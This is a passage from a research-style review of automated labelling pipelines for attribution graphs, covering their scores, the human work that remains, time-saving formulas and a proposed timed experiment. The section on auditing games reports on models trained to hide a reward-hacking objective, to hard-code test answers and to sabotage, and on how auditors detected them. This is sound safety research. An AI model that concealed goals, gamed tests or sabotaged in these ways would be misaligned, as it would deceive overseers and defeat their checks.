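2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing supernode, to no supernode or, rarely, to a new one.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant supernodes, merges those that mean the same thing on this prompt, and moves misplaced features.

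The model also receives the prompt and the three most likely answers, so it can adjust the level of detail. On the Dallas prompt, it might merge several neighbouring states into one group but keep Texas separate. Its several pages of instructions require that names have at most five words, that features that promote a word stay separate from features that represent it, and that groups that only describe grammar be removed. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents for 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for about 585 features.

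Patel, Zhang and Hu compared the groups with the 15 human-annotated graphs published with circuit-tracer. They scored each group in two tests, with a language model as the judge. In the feature test, the judge reads a description of the group and ten feature descriptions, then picks the one feature that belongs to the group. In the text test, it reads ten passages and picks the five that activate the group's features.

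| Groups | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Automated, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Automated, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | |

Human and automated groups scored about the same on the text test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups scored about one point higher than the full automated version. The automated groups did clearly better only on the feature test.

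That lead is hard to interpret because the feature test resembles the pipeline's own grouping method. The pipeline groups features with similar descriptions, and the judge then picks the description that resembles the group's. A person may have grouped two features because they sit in the same place in the graph or feed the same later node, which the descriptions don't show. Patel, Zhang and Hu acknowledge that their pipeline ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections, all of which human readers use.

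The feature test may also understate the human score, because its wrong options come from ungrouped features. The human annotators left most of each graph ungrouped, so a supposedly wrong option could be about the same concept as the group. This can't explain the whole gap, because the pipeline left just as much ungrouped when it used only the top 50 features and still scored 80.8%.

A language model wrote new descriptions for the human groups based on their member features, and the judge never saw the annotators' labels, so the comparison does not test those labels.

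When the groupings differ, it isn't always obvious which is better. For one of two prompts about the season after spring, the pipeline found a group for saying "summer", which is closer to the answer than the human annotator's broader group for seasons and times of year. For the analogy "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the pipeline separated countries, nationalities and languages, while the annotator used fewer, broader groups. The pipeline's finer groups contain more information but take longer to read.

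In a separate test without human annotations, Patel, Zhang and Hu ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a U.S. state as the intermediate step and half with a country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained suitable features but the pipeline hadn't grouped them. The correct answer became more likely when they doubled the intermediate supernode's activity and less likely when they set it to zero, so these groups affect the answer.

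The method works less well on units that are hard to describe. When Patel, Zhang and Hu applied it to neurons on the same questions, it grouped only 22% of them, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On the question about Burlington, the neuron version had no group for Vermont.

### The work left to people

All three pipelines automate the sorting of features and the writing of labels, but people still do the work before and after.

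| Pipeline | Work left to people | Time or cost reported |
|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | Choosing prompts, listing the concepts they expect to find, adapting the word lists to new languages, designing swaps, drawing conclusions | Machine time per graph |
| ADAG | Choosing a set of related prompts, setting the number of groups, setting aside irrelevant groups, checking labels, drawing conclusions | Machine time |
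| LLM annotation | Choosing prompts and a pruning threshold, looking for missed groups, testing the groups with interventions, drawing conclusions | Cost per graph |

None of the three papers reports how long a person took for any of this, how long the 15 reference graphs or the Dallas annotation took to make, or how long the expert needed to describe eight supernodes. That last figure would have been easy to record and would at least have shown how long labeling took without grouping.

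Some of the remaining work needs knowledge of the task. According to the appendix of Birardi and Paulo, the language model that writes the probes receives a list of the concepts the researchers expect to find in the graph. This list is trivial to write for the Dallas example, but for a behaviour that nobody has explained, writing it could be a large part of the analysis, unless the language model can find the concepts by itself.

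Other work is done only once but may need to be repeated when conditions change. Birardi and Paulo tuned their thresholds on a few pilot graphs, then kept them fixed, and Patel, Zhang and Hu refined the instructions for their annotator. When Birardi and Paulo tried a French prompt, their software produced incoherent results until they added French function words and more entries to its list of words to ignore.

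### From matched quality to saved hours

Birardi and Paulo say their technique reduces the human labor of producing supernode labels, and Patel, Zhang and Hu present theirs as automating a labor-intensive step. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence in the papers is about quality, showing that automated groups or labels can match human ones on certain scores. Without further assumptions, it does not show that a pipeline saves the hour or two people reportedly spend on a graph.

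A test on arithmetic suggests that the scores don't always measure what a researcher needs. Lindsey and colleagues had traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku to two parallel routes. Patel, Zhang and Hu then annotated graphs for about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism, according to a language model that sorted them. About 65% were named after things visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and 29% had names indicating only that the model was about to write some number.

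In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% in the feature test and 70% in the text test. Patel, Zhang and Hu conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group can reveal nothing important. A researcher given these annotations would still have to work out how the model adds. Gemma-2-2B may add differently from Haiku, so even a perfect annotation might not show the same two routes, though it should presumably show more than digits and plus signs.

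Language models also produce most of the scores. Patel, Zhang and Hu tried judge models from three companies, and the automated groups led in the feature test with every judge, so the result doesn't depend on a single one. It could still depend on something that language models have in common. None of the three teams tested whether people understood the model better or faster with the automated annotations or the human ones.

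The swap test of Birardi and Paulo avoids this problem because it counts the answers of the model under study. But it measures whether a set of features can steer the model, which doesn't require people to understand the features. A group of 97 features and a group of 4 can steer the model equally well, but a person can check the group of 4 in a few minutes.

The 15 reference graphs come from a demonstration of circuit-tracer, for which the human annotators needed only enough features to make the point and could ignore the rest. They weren't trying to get high scores. If they had tried to cover as much of the graph as possible, or to write descriptions that let a simulator predict activity, they would probably have worked differently and might have taken longer. They therefore spent their time on a different goal from the one the score measures, and matching their score doesn't show that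 a pipeline has done the same work.

The comparisons also rely on easy and familiar material. Two of them use the Dallas question, which researchers had already analysed several times, and the 15 reference graphs cover tasks like simple sums, analogies and subject-verb agreement. In the test with 100 capitals, Patel, Zhang and Hu knew which state or country should appear in each graph, so they searched the labels for its name and found that three graphs lacked it. Someone studying an unknown behaviour doesn't know in advance what should appear, so a graph with a missing supernode would look complete to them.

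Readers have to check an automated annotation before relying on it, and the time they save depends largely on how long this takes. If opening a few features in each group is enough, checking will be much faster than starting from scratch. Checking could take nearly as long as manual annotation if the reader also has to search the ungrouped features for something the pipeline missed. In the larger graphs of Patel, Zhang and Hu, about 380 of 585 features stay ungrouped. Still, a draft with readable descriptions and mostly sensible groups should save an experienced reader some time on most graphs.

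Automation can also make possible analyses that nobody would do by hand, such as the search through 1,000 Wikipedia prompts. If the graphs for these prompts cost about as much to annotate as the capitals graphs, annotating them all cost between $30 and $60. A larger model, GPT-5.4, then rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. Patel, Zhang and Hu used the ratings to choose ten graphs to review themselves.

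One of the two graphs that Patel, Zhang and Hu found interesting was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model continues with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text mentions no water, and the model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may therefore have represented the river before naming it. The other graph was for a sentence about an Academy Award, where the model represented several award categories at once before it produced "Animated". Patel, Zhang and Hu report no interventions on either graph, so both explanations are still hypotheses. They also don't report reviewing ten random graphs for comparison, so it is unclear how much the ratings helped.

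## Timed studies and how to measure a saving

To show that automated annotation saves time, someone would have to time people analysing graphs with and without it. No published study appears to have done this for attribution graphs or for circuits found by patching, although an obscure or unpublished one may exist. The closest studies timed people on other tasks, or gave everyone the same amount of time and measured something else.

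### Studies of people using interpretability tools

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that lets people without an AI background try activation patching. In one example, the user drags an internal state from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower to one about the Colosseum, and the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". They randomly assigned 32 people to this tool and 29 to Transformer Explainer, which teaches how a language model is built. The median participant finished the whole session in 54 minutes.

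Everyone then answered 13 questions about language models. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 correct answers and the other group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so the study doesn't show which tool taught more. It also doesn't show how long an analysis takes, because nobody had to explain a model's behaviour.

The study shows how hard such comparisons are. Even with 61 people, it could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. The PatchLens group rated its understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30) but answered fewer questions correctly. Both differences could be due to chance, but a study that relied on self-ratings would have favoured PatchLens.

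*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to labeling. It describes software that helps users find features that match a concept. Twelve computer science students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They gave every part of the software an average rating above 4 out of 5. But no group did the same tasks with another tool, and Li and colleagues don't report how quickly each student finished or how many chose a suitable feature.

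Lincroft and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, people who used a teaching tool called TransforLearn answered several questions about the transformer architecture significantly faster than people who had read a blog tutorial. So it is feasible to time people using this kind of software, though answering a question about architecture is a much smaller task than reading an attribution graph.

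### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking and conceal that objective, then gave four teams a limited time to find it. Reward hacking means getting a high score from whatever grades the model's answers without doing what its developers wanted. Three of the teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't report how long each team took.

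Later audits have also measured success rather than hours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones.

Even if we had precise times from an audit, we would not know how long a circuit analysis takes. An auditor only has to find out what a model does, while a circuit analyst usually starts with a known behaviour and has to find out how the model produces it. An auditor may also succeed just by talking to the model, without looking at any features.

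Sheshadri and colleagues showed that an audit may depend little on looking inside the model. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which could write about 25,000 tokens before it had to submit ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which only generated varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internal values did less well. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

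These audits are still relevant to automated annotation because they compared a tool's output with what an investigator achieved by using it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which surfaced good evidence often didn't help the agent. In one case, the agent saw features about competitive programming, which pointed towards the hidden behaviour of hard-coding answers to tests, but it kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In another test, agents that could read summaries of earlier conversations questioned the model only about a third as often and missed things they would normally have found. People may use evidence better than a small AI agent does, but well-scored supernodes could still mislead or distract a human reader in the same ways, and nobody has tested this.

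Lindsey and colleagues suggested a more suitable measure in their 2025 survey of circuit research. They proposed comparing tools through auditing games that would measure "the time taken from observing a novel model behaviour to finding a correct hypothesis" and validating it. They left open how to define and measure this time.

Besides annotation, this measure includes the time spent choosing prompts, reading graphs that turn out to be useless, and running interventions. A pipeline that groups features in minutes would show little saving if its users then spent a day finding out that the groups were irrelevant. The result would also depend on how detailed a hypothesis has to be. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presented evidence that Claude plans its rhymes, but *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* notes that fully characterising such planning became the subject of separate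 papers. A study could stop timing once there is evidence of planning, or only once the planning is fully characterised.

### Why estimates of time saved are weak evidence

People can be very wrong about how much time a tool saves them, so asking the users of a pipeline is not a reliable substitute for a timed study. In a 2025 trial, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the capabilities of AI systems, gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks from projects they were already working on, and allowed them to use AI tools for half of the tasks. *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the developers expected AI to reduce the time per task by 24%, but it increased the time by 19%.

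The Decoder reports that after finishing the work, the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster. Outside experts in business and machine learning had also predicted savings. If the same error occurred with attribution graphs, someone who normally needs two hours might believe that a pipeline had cut this to 96 minutes when the work had taken 143.

The developers lost time writing prompts, waiting for results and cleaning up code that was useful but didn't fit the project. They also knew things about their own projects that the AI didn't. A researcher who corrects automated supernodes does similar work, and may know things about the behaviour that the pipeline doesn't take into account.

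The trial tested early-2025 coding tools, so it doesn't show that annotation pipelines slow people down. Even for the coding tools, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. The trial is also more relevant to estimated savings than to estimated durations. A person can remember that a graph takes about two hours, but to estimate how much time a tool saved, they also have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. The published estimates of manual hours could therefore be roughly right even if an estimate of the saving would be badly wrong.

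A larger follow-up, begun in August 2025, ran into different problems. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by then than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

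The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks AI would have helped with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing other work and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) called this type of trial "now unreliable".

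Researchers who get used to automated annotation may become reluctant to label hundreds of features by hand, so a fair comparison of the two methods will be easier to run while people still use both.

### Calculating the saving

Suppose that *m* is the number of hours a person needs to produce one usable graph by hand, and *r* is the number of human hours that remain when a pipeline does the grouping and labeling, mostly for checking and correction. Setting up the pipeline takes *s* hours, spread over *N* graphs. The share of human time saved is then

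saving = 1 − (*r* + *s*/*N*) / *m*

This example uses *m* = 2, which is in line with the published estimates, and invented values of *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 40. For 10 graphs, manual work takes 20 hours, while the pipeline takes 45 (5 for checking and 40 for setup), more than twice as long. For 100 graphs, manual work takes 200 hours and the pipeline 90, a saving of 55%. The two break even when *N* = *s* / (*m* − *r*), which is 26.7 here, so the pipeline starts to save time with the 27th graph. The saving can't exceed 1 − *r*/*m*, or 75% here, however many graphs are analyzed. If checking takes as long as manual annotation, the pipeline never saves any time.

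The setup hours should include only work that manual annotation doesn't need. Both methods require a trained transcoder and software that generates graphs, so the time spent on those should be left out. The setup hours are then the time it takes to write and test the pipeline, or just to learn it if somebody else has published it. The price of the language model hardly matters, because the 60 cents it costs to annotate one of the larger graphs would buy 43 seconds of work at the $50 an hour that METR paid its developers.

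The result is sensitive to the inputs, as the next table shows. Each row changes one thing about the example.

| Change | Saving over 100 graphs | Graphs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27 |
| Manual annotation takes 1 hour | 10% | 80 |
| Checking takes 1.5 hours | 5% | 80 |
| The analyst waits 20 minutes for each graph | 38% | 35 |
| One graph in ten has an error that costs 5 hours later | 30% | 40 |
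| Setup takes 4 hours | 73% | 3 |

The published range for manual annotation is one to two hours, so a saving of 55% measured against two hours would be only 10% measured against one. Checking time matters just as much, but there is no estimate of it.

### What can distort the result

The formula assumes that both methods produce equally good graphs. If the automated graph is worse, part of the apparent saving comes from work left undone. It could also be better, for example because it covers features a person would have skipped, and then the formula understates the benefit. Some developers in METR's follow-up said their code differed in quality, documentation or testing depending on whether they had used AI. The simplest remedy is to set a quality standard in advance and measure how long people take to reach it with each method.

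Errors that surface late are easy to leave out, because the time log for a graph usually ends when its diagram is finished. If a wrong label leads a researcher to spend five hours on pointless interventions, those hours should be included in *r*, even if they come days later. People make labeling mistakes too, so only errors beyond those a person would have made should count against the pipeline. A researcher who skips the check will record a very low *r* but may lose time to undetected errors later.

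Counting failed graphs for only one method distorts the measured saving. In the earlier example with one usable graph in four, a usable graph took 3.5 hours by hand, including 30 minutes for each of the three failures. If the reader spends 30 minutes on every graph with the pipeline, usable or not, a usable graph takes 2 hours, and the saving before setup is 43%. Comparing the 3.5 hours with the 30 minutes for a single successful graph would overstate the saving as 86%. If the automated labels let the reader recognise a bad graph in six minutes, a usable graph would take only 0.8 hours, and the saving would be 77%.

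A pipeline can't fix every failure. Lindsey and colleagues say that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits, and better labels for the remaining features wouldn't change that.

The analyst's experience affects both *m* and *r*. If a beginner annotates by hand and an expert checks the automated version, most of the difference in time may come from their experience rather than the pipeline. The pipeline could also save beginners and experts different amounts of time. A beginner might gain more from ready-made labels but also accept wrong ones that an expert would notice. People also work faster on a graph the second time, so having the same person annotate it by hand and then check the automated version will overstate the saving.

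The largest distortion in estimates of time saved comes from counting hours that nobody would have spent. Nobody would have hand-annotated the 1,000 Wikipedia graphs in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, so the pipeline did not free up the hours that work would have taken.

A team that would have spent 40 hours annotating 20 graphs by hand might instead spend 40 hours setting up a pipeline, run it on 1,000 graphs, and check 50 of them at half an hour each. It would work 65 hours, 25 more than without the pipeline. The team could truthfully say that it annotated 1,000 graphs in a small fraction of the time manual annotation would take, and the extra hours may be worthwhile if the search turns up something new. The team should report that benefit as discoveries per hour worked. METR ran into a related problem when developers said they took on different kinds of tasks once they had AI agents.

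### An experiment that could settle the question

In a convincing experiment, people would explain graphs, a random half of which had automated annotations, and researchers would measure how long they took to reach a correct explanation. METR's options for future trials include fixed tasks and short, intensive, better-paid sessions. Both would suit this experiment, because analysts couldn't leave out tedious graphs if they didn't choose which ones to explain.

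The hardest part is finding tasks with known answers. Small artificial models can have a fully known algorithm, but reading them is unlike reading a language model. Implanting a behaviour, as in an auditing game, tells the experimenters what the behaviour is but not which circuit produces it. The best option is probably for several experts to analyse a set of real graphs thoroughly, test their explanations with interventions, and keep the results secret until the experiment is over. The Dallas prompt would be useless because anyone in the field knows the answer. The experimenters should also have a language model guess the mechanism from the prompt alone, and drop the tasks it gets right. Just as Treutlein and colleagues included harmless models in their audit, the experimenters could include a few graphs with no readable mechanism, to show whether automated labels lead people to explain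 things that aren't there.

Each analyst can see a given graph only once because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out about auditing games, people can't repeat the task after learning the answer. Every analyst should therefore interpret some graphs with automated annotations and others without, in random order. Each graph should have annotations for half of the analysts and not for the rest, so that differences between people and between graphs largely cancel out. A third condition could give analysts the model but no graph. Lindsey and colleagues say that simply trying suitable prompts can be highly effective for forming hypotheses, and if that turned out to be faster than using a graph, a saving in annotation time would matter less.

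The software should log time automatically and record waiting separately from active work. The clock should run until the analyst submits an explanation, including time spent on corrections and interventions. The study needs a time limit, perhaps four hours, and analysts who reach it should stay in the results as unfinished, because leaving them out would make the slower method look faster than it is. Asking analysts to estimate their time before and after the task would also show how far to trust published estimates.

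Scoring must be blind to which explanations came from automated annotations, so scorers shouldn't see the supernode names, whose style could reveal this. A fair test is to ask analysts to predict the results of interventions they haven't seen, such as what the model will answer when a certain feature is suppressed. A computer can score these predictions. Comparing each explanation with a single reference answer would be less fair, because sound methods can give different pictures of the same behaviour. For example, Lindsey and colleagues report that when the company Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder to study how GPT-2 compares years, it got a somewhat different picture from the earlier patching study.

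The number of sessions depends on how large a saving the experiment has to detect. A standard approximation for the sessions needed in each condition is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times and *δ* is the logarithm of the ratio between the two typical times. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With *σ* = 0.6, times typically vary by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. METR's interval for its first trial implies a similar spread, if its 246 tasks were evenly split and independent of each other.

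Detecting a reduction of 10% would then take more than 500 sessions per condition, compared with 35 for a reduction of one third and 12 for a reduction of one half. Twelve analysts with six graphs each would provide 72 sessions in total, enough to detect a reduction of one third. If a manual session takes two hours, the experiment would need about 120 hours of analyst time, or $18,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial. Preparing and validating the tasks would probably cost more than that.
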